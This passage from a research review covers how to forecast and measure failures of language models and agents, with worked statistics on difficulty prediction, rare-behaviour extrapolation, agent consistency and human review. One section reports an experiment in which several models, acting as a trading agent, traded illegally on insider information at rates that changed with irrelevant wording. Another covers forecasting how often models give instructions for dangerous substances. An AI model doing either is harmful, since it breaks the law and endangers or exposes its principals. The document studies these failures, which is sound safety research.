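The AMC problems allow a more direct comparison because they have difficulty ratings based on students' results. Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted these human ratings from a model's activations with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. But the forecasts of the model's own success were better at predicting its failures at every reasoning level. As gpt-oss-20b reasoned more, the correlation between the difficulty forecast for the model and the human ratings fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. The model wrote longer answers to problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

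A more detailed description of difficulty works better than a single rating. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe, a method that rates what a question requires on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A further measure records how hard it is to guess the answer. A language model assigns the scores using written rules that people can also apply.

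The researchers did this for 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, then trained a forecaster for each of 15 models on these 19 numbers. They compared these forecasters with a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to predict success from the full text. On questions from the same tasks as the training data, both methods had an average AUROC of 0.84. On tasks left out of the training data, the scale-based forecasters scored 0.81 and the Llama forecaster 0.79. When they left out whole benchmarks, the scale-based forecasters fell to 0.75 and the Llama forecaster dropped more sharply. The scale-based forecasts were also well calibrated, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

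### Benchmarks of predictability

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris et al., 2025) proposes scoring a model together with a forecaster, which rejects the questions it expects the model to get wrong. The main score is the share of questions the forecaster can accept while keeping the model's error rate on them at or below a chosen limit. For example, if the forecaster can accept 400 of 1,000 questions and the model gets at most 20 of those wrong, the pair scores 40% at a limit of 5%. Under this score, a model that always fails can't win just because its failures are perfectly predictable.

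One study tested 492 pairs of a model and a forecaster, using 41 models and forecasters that combined one of four ways of turning a question's text into numbers with one of three kinds of classifier. It trained the forecasters on part of MMLU-Pro and tested them on the rest. Most had an AUROC close to 0.5, and only a few came near 0.7. Results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. When the allowed error rate was below 5%, the forecasters could accept almost no questions, even on MMLU-Pro.

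The gap between these results and ADeLe's 0.84 is partly due to ADeLe's better features, but probably also to its wider mix of questions. Suppose half of the questions come from a benchmark on which a model scores 95% and half from one on which it scores 50%. A forecaster who knows only which benchmark a question comes from will have an AUROC of 0.78 overall, but 0.5 within each benchmark. ADeLe's questions range from simple date arithmetic to olympiad math, while PredictaBoard tests forecasts within MMLU-Pro. A high AUROC on a broad collection therefore doesn't guarantee useful forecasts for someone whose questions are all of one kind.

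### Poor features or decisive details

There are two common explanations for why failures look unpredictable. One, held by Pacchiardi and colleagues, is that forecasters use poor features, and errors that at first seem random may become predictable once better features reveal the pattern. The other is that small details of the input decide the outcome, so no general description of a question is enough to predict it.

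The probes support the first explanation, since they often predicted much better than the wording of the same questions did. So do Blandfort and Pawar's results, which account for measurement noise. A model's typical prediction about itself, made after seeing the test items, reached 27% of the highest correlation the noise allowed, while predictions from other models' behaviour reached 69%. Much of the behaviour was therefore predictable from information missing from the models' predictions about themselves. But this behaviour was measured as rates over groups of items, and averaging removes the effect of small details.

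Results on single questions better support the second explanation. GPT-4 went from almost never solving the problem about Alice's brothers and sisters to almost always solving it when only the numbers changed. Any sensible difficulty rating would lead to nearly the same forecast for those versions. Mostly the same school subjects are hard for different models, but Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between models in how irrelevant text changed their answers. A forecaster can therefore use other models' results to estimate a question's general difficulty, but not to predict which answers irrelevant text will change.

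The two explanations are compatible. A failure that depends on a small detail can still be perfectly repeatable, but most features used to predict failures leave that detail out. Activations are more promising predictors because they depend on the exact text. For long reasoning, though, there may be no accurate way to predict failures with much less computation than running the model.

Researchers could measure how much each explanation contributes by running every question many times to estimate its probability of success. These probabilities would determine the highest accuracy any forecaster could reach on single runs. The gap between a forecaster's accuracy and that limit would show how much better features could still add, and the remaining errors would be due to chance.

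### Forecasts for altered inputs

None of these studies tested whether a forecaster trained on clean questions still works when someone adds typos, rewords the questions or puts irrelevant text in front of them. The tests on new tasks and benchmarks don't show this, because they use different questions rather than altered versions of the same ones.

Forecasters would probably fail in different ways. ADeLe's scales mostly describe what a question requires, so their forecasts should change little after a few typos and would miss most changed answers. Surprisal would rise with almost any typo, including harmless ones, so it could cause many false alarms. A probe might detect real damage, but the altered text could also produce activations unlike those in its training data. Margins show which answers are at risk, but Zhang and colleagues found that a model's uncertainty is almost no help in predicting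 the direction of a change.

A good overall score could hide a complete failure to predict flips. In the example of 1,000 questions with 60 losses and 60 gains, suppose a forecaster is given every outcome on the clean text and predicts the same outcome for the altered text. It is right on 880 questions and has an AUROC of 0.81, although it missed all 120 flips. Researchers should also score forecasts separately on the 800 questions that the model first got right. This forecaster makes the same prediction for all 800, so its AUROC for finding the 60 losses is 0.5.

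## What test scores say about a model in use

A test score can be used to estimate how often a model will fail on inputs from the same source as the test. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly. The best estimate of its failure rate is 5%, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between about 3.6 and 6.4%. In a million similar questions, the model would fail on roughly 36,000 to 64,000, but the score doesn't help predict which ones.

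Even a perfect score leaves room for many failures. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, its chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a failure is (1 − p)^1,000. That chance is still 5% when p is 0.3%, so 1,000 trials without a failure are compatible with about 3,000 failures in a million. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit (at 95% confidence) is 3 divided by the number of trials:

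| Trials without a failure | Failures still possible in a million |
|---|---|
| 100 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 |

### When the inputs in use differ from the test

These ranges allow for the luck of the draw, but not for a test that draws from the wrong source. Suppose 80% of the test questions are easy and 20% are hard, while users ask equal numbers of each:

| | Failures on easy questions | Failures on hard questions | Failures in the test | Failures in use |
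|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 21% | 5.0% | 11.0% |
| Model B | 4% | 10% | 5.2% | 7.0% |

Model A would fail 110,000 times in a million queries, far outside the range of 36,000 to 64,000. The models' ranking also changes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that rankings of AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) vary with which tasks are sampled and the mix of easy and hard ones.

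An evaluator who knows the real mix can correct the estimate:

failure rate in use = sum of (share of each kind of input in use × failure rate on that kind)

This works only if the failure rate within each kind is the same in the test and in use. "Easy" and "hard" are poor categories if typos, irrelevant text or particular numbers determine which answers fail.

A benchmark normally includes each question once, but thousands of people may ask a popular chatbot the same question. If one question makes up 2% of queries and the model always gets it wrong, that question alone causes 20,000 failures per million queries.

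Engineers in other fields deal with this problem by specifying the conditions in advance. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the classical definition of reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. This definition requires a clear definition of failure, a known distribution of demands and limits on the operating conditions. They argue that AI agents currently have none of these. An agent may encounter web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance, and it may reach the right result by breaking a rule.

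### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in a test

Some behaviours, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous substance, matter even if they occur only once in a million queries. A test of 1,000 queries will usually contain no example. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses each test query's elicitation probability to estimate the risk. This is the chance that the model responds to the query with the unwanted behaviour on any one run, and it may be 1 in 10,000 even for a query that produced a harmless answer in the test.

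Most of the risk often comes from the queries with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest you would expect to find among n queries. The forecast assumes that

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−β)

where C and β are positive constants. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −log Q(n) by the same fraction. In this invented example, the fraction is two thirds:

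| Queries | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Highest probability expected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.00 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4.00 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

A developer could measure the first two rows and extrapolate the others. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the constants to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. The maximums of large samples tend towards one of three families of curves, and the researchers assume that the Gumbel distribution, one of the three, applies.

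They also forecast the chance that at least one of n responses shows the behaviour:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, this chance is about 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other forecasts must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the queries, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they give a developer false confidence.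 This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

In most of these tests, the researchers used one exact sentence as the behaviour because they could read its probability directly from the model. In a smaller test closer to real use, they sampled at least 100 answers per query and counted the answers that contained a key term. Their predictions of whether the highest probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

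The method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the queries in use. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the source changes, as it may when people who want harmful information change their approach after a refusal. The forecast also depends heavily on which ten queries happen to rank highest. The researchers checked it only for up to about a thousand times as many queries as were in the test set, while a popular model may answer billions.

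*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same branch of statistics to estimate the chance that at least one of n new queries will have a risk above some limit. If a share F of queries is below the limit, that chance is 1 − F^n. With one query in 1,000 above the limit, it is 63% for 1,000 new queries and 99.3% for 5,000. The paper tested this method on 309 queries in 25 wordings each, using 30% of the total for estimation and 70% for checking, so it extrapolated much less far than Jones and colleagues did.

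Developers could also improve these forecasts by changing the model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model so that a fixed forecasting method predicts its most extreme risks more accurately.

### Measuring very low failure rates

Forecasting extrapolates beyond the data. An evaluator who wants to measure a low failure rate directly needs a very large number of runs:

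runs needed = (1 − p) / (p × r²)

Here p is the failure rate and r is the acceptable standard error as a fraction of p. For r = 10%, measuring a failure rate of 1% takes about 10,000 runs, and measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 10 million.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, reduced this number by searching where failures are common. ("Five nines" means 99.999% success.) They took school math problems, replaced the names and numbers with blanks, and generated about 100,000 versions of each problem. They gave each model several attempts at each version and counted only its most common answer, which removes most chance errors.

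The remaining failures were concentrated in a few versions. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures at its low reasoning setting occurred when two sevenths of the golf balls were blue. In one of these, the model calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In a problem about the ratio of sugar to water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures occurred when the recipe called for one part water. With that value, the model tended to convert cups into teaspoons for no reason.

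An evaluator can exploit such patterns through importance sampling, which means testing the risky inputs more often than they occur and giving each result less weight to compensate:

weight = how often the input occurs in the target population / how often the evaluator draws it

Suppose a model fails a tenth of the time on 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest, so its true failure rate is 0.1%. In 1,000 ordinary runs you would expect one failure, and the standard error would be as large as the estimate. If you instead draw half of the 1,000 inputs from the risky 1%, you would expect 50 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so together they count as one failure in 1,000. The estimate is still 0.1%, but the standard error falls to about 14% of it.

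Evaluators don't usually know the risky group in advance. Kim and colleagues found it by drawing inputs evenly, looking at which values appeared in the failures, drawing those values more often, and repeating the process ten times. They still drew some inputs evenly to avoid missing other failures. When they drew a tenth of the inputs evenly and used the largest number of attempts per version, the method needed between 1 and 17 times fewer runs than even sampling for 16 of the 17 combinations of model and problem, and 156 times fewer for the other. Each run here is a vote among 16 or 24 attempts, so the actual amount of computing is higher. The method helps less when failures are spread widely or when there is no vote to remove chance errors.

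On one problem, all three models were right more than 99.9% of the time, but their failure rates ranged from 0.025% to 0.061%. An ordinary benchmark of 1,000 questions couldn't have distinguished them. These rates apply when every value in the problem is equally likely. If users' questions included two sevenths twice as often as the test questions did, gpt-oss-20b's failure rate on the juggling problem would rise by about 80%.

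Measuring very low failure rates requires an accurate answer key. If 1% of the reference answers are wrong, an evaluator can't tell whether a model fails 0.1% or 0.01% of the time. Researchers have found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer service requests.

### Failures over many steps

A failure rate per step doesn't determine the failure rate for a whole task. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If failures are independent, it completes a task of 20 steps 82% of the time. But perhaps one case in a hundred always fails and the rest never do. The agent still gets 99% of steps right, and now it also completes 99% of tasks:

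| Steps in the task | Success if failures are independent | Success if one case in 100 always fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 99% |

Retrying a failed 20-step task once raises the success rate from 82% to 97% if failures are independent, but it doesn't help with a case that always fails. Retrying also requires a way to notice the failure and undo what the agent has done, which is hard if it has sent an email or issued a refund.

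Real agents probably fall between these extremes. If an agent has a 0.5% chance of failing at each step in half of the cases and a 1.5% chance in the other half, the average is still 1%, but it completes 41% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. As long as the steps within each case are independent, any such variation makes long tasks more likely to succeed than if every case had the average failure rate. One error can also make later errors more likely, or the agent can notice it and recover. An evaluator therefore has to test whole tasks of realistic length.

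### Agents that don't repeat their successes

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 on two sets of agent tasks. The first was 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants that involves searching the web and working with files, and the second was the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had passed an earlier check for errors. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it.

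They measure outcome consistency as the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half of the time scores 0. In the example with 20 steps, the agent with independent failures would score 0.40 and the agent with fixed failures would score 1. Five attempts are too few to measure this precisely, and the error goes in one direction. Chance adds 4p(1 − p)/5 to the score on average, so the first agent would appear to score about 0.52.

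Overall reliability improved much less than accuracy over the two years. Agents often failed when they repeated a task they could solve, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. *Agent: GPT-5.5*, a page of online results for an OpenAI model released in April 2026, lists an accuracy of 62.8% and a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark, and 79.5% and 0.84 on the other. The consistency score measures how similar the agent's outcomes, actions and costs were from run to run.

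The agents' confidence became better calibrated over time. Their ability to tell successes from failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Most models handled simulated software faults and changes in data formats well, but rewording the instructions still caused large drops in performance for some.

The robustness scores divide accuracy under altered conditions by accuracy under normal conditions, capped at 1. An agent that loses 60 correct results and gains 60 others would therefore get a perfect score.

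While agents still fail, it makes sense to measure reliability separately from capability, because an owner can learn to avoid tasks that an agent always fails, but not failures that change from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues agree with the objection that a model capable enough never to fail would be reliable anyway, but point out that current agents are far from that.

The severity of a failure matters as well as its frequency. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes most agent failures as harmless and a few as catastrophic. An agent that sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder could have the same accuracy as one that sometimes deletes the file. Rabanser and colleagues score rule violations and their severity separately, and leave them out of the overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare catastrophic failures.

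### Whether longer reasoning makes errors less consistent

Whether a second attempt would help depends on how much of a model's error is due to chance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by collecting at least 30 answers to most questions and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. The main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and approaches 1 as its mistakes become entirely inconsistent.

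When answers are simply right or wrong, the measure has a practical meaning. For a question with success probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Over many questions,

error-incoherence = sum of p(1 − p) / sum of (1 − p)

This is the chance that a second attempt would succeed where a randomly chosen first attempt failed. The researchers scored programming tasks in essentially this way, by recording which automatic checks each program passed. Their main measure for multiple-choice questions defined error differently, but they found the same pattern with the squared version.

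The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, all from 2025. On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, though their accuracy was similar.

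Larger reasoning budgets had the opposite but much smaller effect, slightly reducing error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers reduced it more by averaging several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, which lowered variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and slightly less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

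The blogger RobertM criticizes that conclusion in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, arguing that the share of error due to variance, or error-incoherence, reveals little about how dangerous a system is. Suppose a larger model reduces squared bias from 0.10 to 0.01 and variance from 0.10 to 0.04. Its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, even though its answers are more accurate and more consistent. RobertM also objects to drawing conclusions about far more capable AI from these experiments. A member of the research team replied that "coherence" had been a confusing name for consistency between attempts, and accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

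The finding about reasoning length is stronger, but its cause is uncertain. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one can. If so, the pattern would come from the questions, regardless of the model. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that a single measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. Neither point changes the practical implication that, for tasks like these, a larger share of failures might disappear on a second attempt on long problems than on short ones.

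### Wording and rule violations

Wording can also change whether a model follows a rule. In one experiment, researchers had seven models act as a stock-trading agent for a struggling company. A colleague passed on inside information about a merger, and the model had to decide whether to illegally trade on it. The researchers wrote 36 variations of the scenario, with different names, formatting or phrasing, and ran each 300 times at a temperature of 0.7.

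GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to break the law under every wording. The violation rates of the other four (DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-235B) varied enormously. Changing only the company's name had this effect on Llama:

| Company name | Runs with illegal trading |
|---|---|
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% |
| WhiteStone Inc | 77.3% |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% |
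| Meridian Partners | 43.0% |

Across all the wordings, Llama's highest and lowest violation rates differed by 88.7 percentage points. If all 37 wordings had the same underlying violation rate, chance alone would separate the highest and lowest by only about 12 points, with 300 runs each. Some of the full rewrites changed small details, such as a loss of 7% becoming 8%, but the company names were irrelevant to the decision.

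This is a single scenario, so it doesn't show how often wording affects conduct in general. The three law-abiding models each completed 11,100 runs without a violation, but those runs used only 37 wordings. If the outcome depends mainly on wording, the relevant sample is the 37 wordings. Even if the researchers had picked them at random from everything a user might write, up to about 8% of other wordings could still lead to violations. Treating each run as a separate sample would understate this risk, because it would put the upper limit at about 270 violations per million runs.

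### What different checks can catch

An evaluator can look beyond the average in several ways:

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the same input repeatedly | Answers that vary by chance | Mistakes the model makes every time | More computing |
| Testing variants of each input | Answers that depend on wording or format | Mistakes that occur in every variant | Writing variants and checking their meaning |
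| Reporting the worst-hit tenth of questions | Large losses that gains elsewhere hide | Failures on inputs outside the test | Extra runs to separate real losses from chance |
| Human review | Mistakes a reviewer can recognise, including repeated ones | Convincing mistakes | A person's time for every output |

The computing costs multiply. Testing 1,000 questions in ten wordings with 20 runs each takes 200,000 runs instead of 1,000.

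For an evaluator who only wants a precise average, running new questions is better than repeating the same ones. If a model has 80% accuracy, and half of the variance is between questions and half is between runs of the same question, asking 10,000 questions once gives a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, while asking 1,000 questions ten times each gives 0.9. Repeated runs are useful because they show which failures recur, and therefore whether voting or retrying would help.

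Human review can prevent harm as well as measure it. Rabanser and colleagues note that programmers can benefit from an unreliable coding assistant because they check its suggestions before using them. When a chatbot answers customers directly, nobody checks its answers first. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, but the airline's policy did not allow this. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages.

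Reviewing a million outputs at one minute each takes nearly 17,000 hours. If the model fails on 5% of them and reviewers notice 80% of the failures, 10,000 failures still get through. Predicting which outputs are likely to be wrong can reduce the work. If the riskiest fifth of outputs contains half of the failures, reviewing only that fifth takes about 3,300 hours and catches 20,000 of the 50,000 failures.

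Reviewing a small random sample of real outputs catches few errors, but it lets reviewers estimate the failure rate on the inputs people actually send. A benchmark can't provide that estimate if its questions come from elsewhere. If careful reviewers find 110 failures in 1,000 outputs, the failure rate in use is probably between 9% and 13%, whatever the model scored on the test. The estimate goes out of date when the users, the model or the software around it changes, so someone has to repeat the review.

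Rabanser and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include repeated runs and altered conditions, and that evaluators rerun the benchmarks regularly. They also suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must meet before it moves from a trial to real use, with stricter requirements for agents that act without human approval. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but they would not accept it as an autonomous system.
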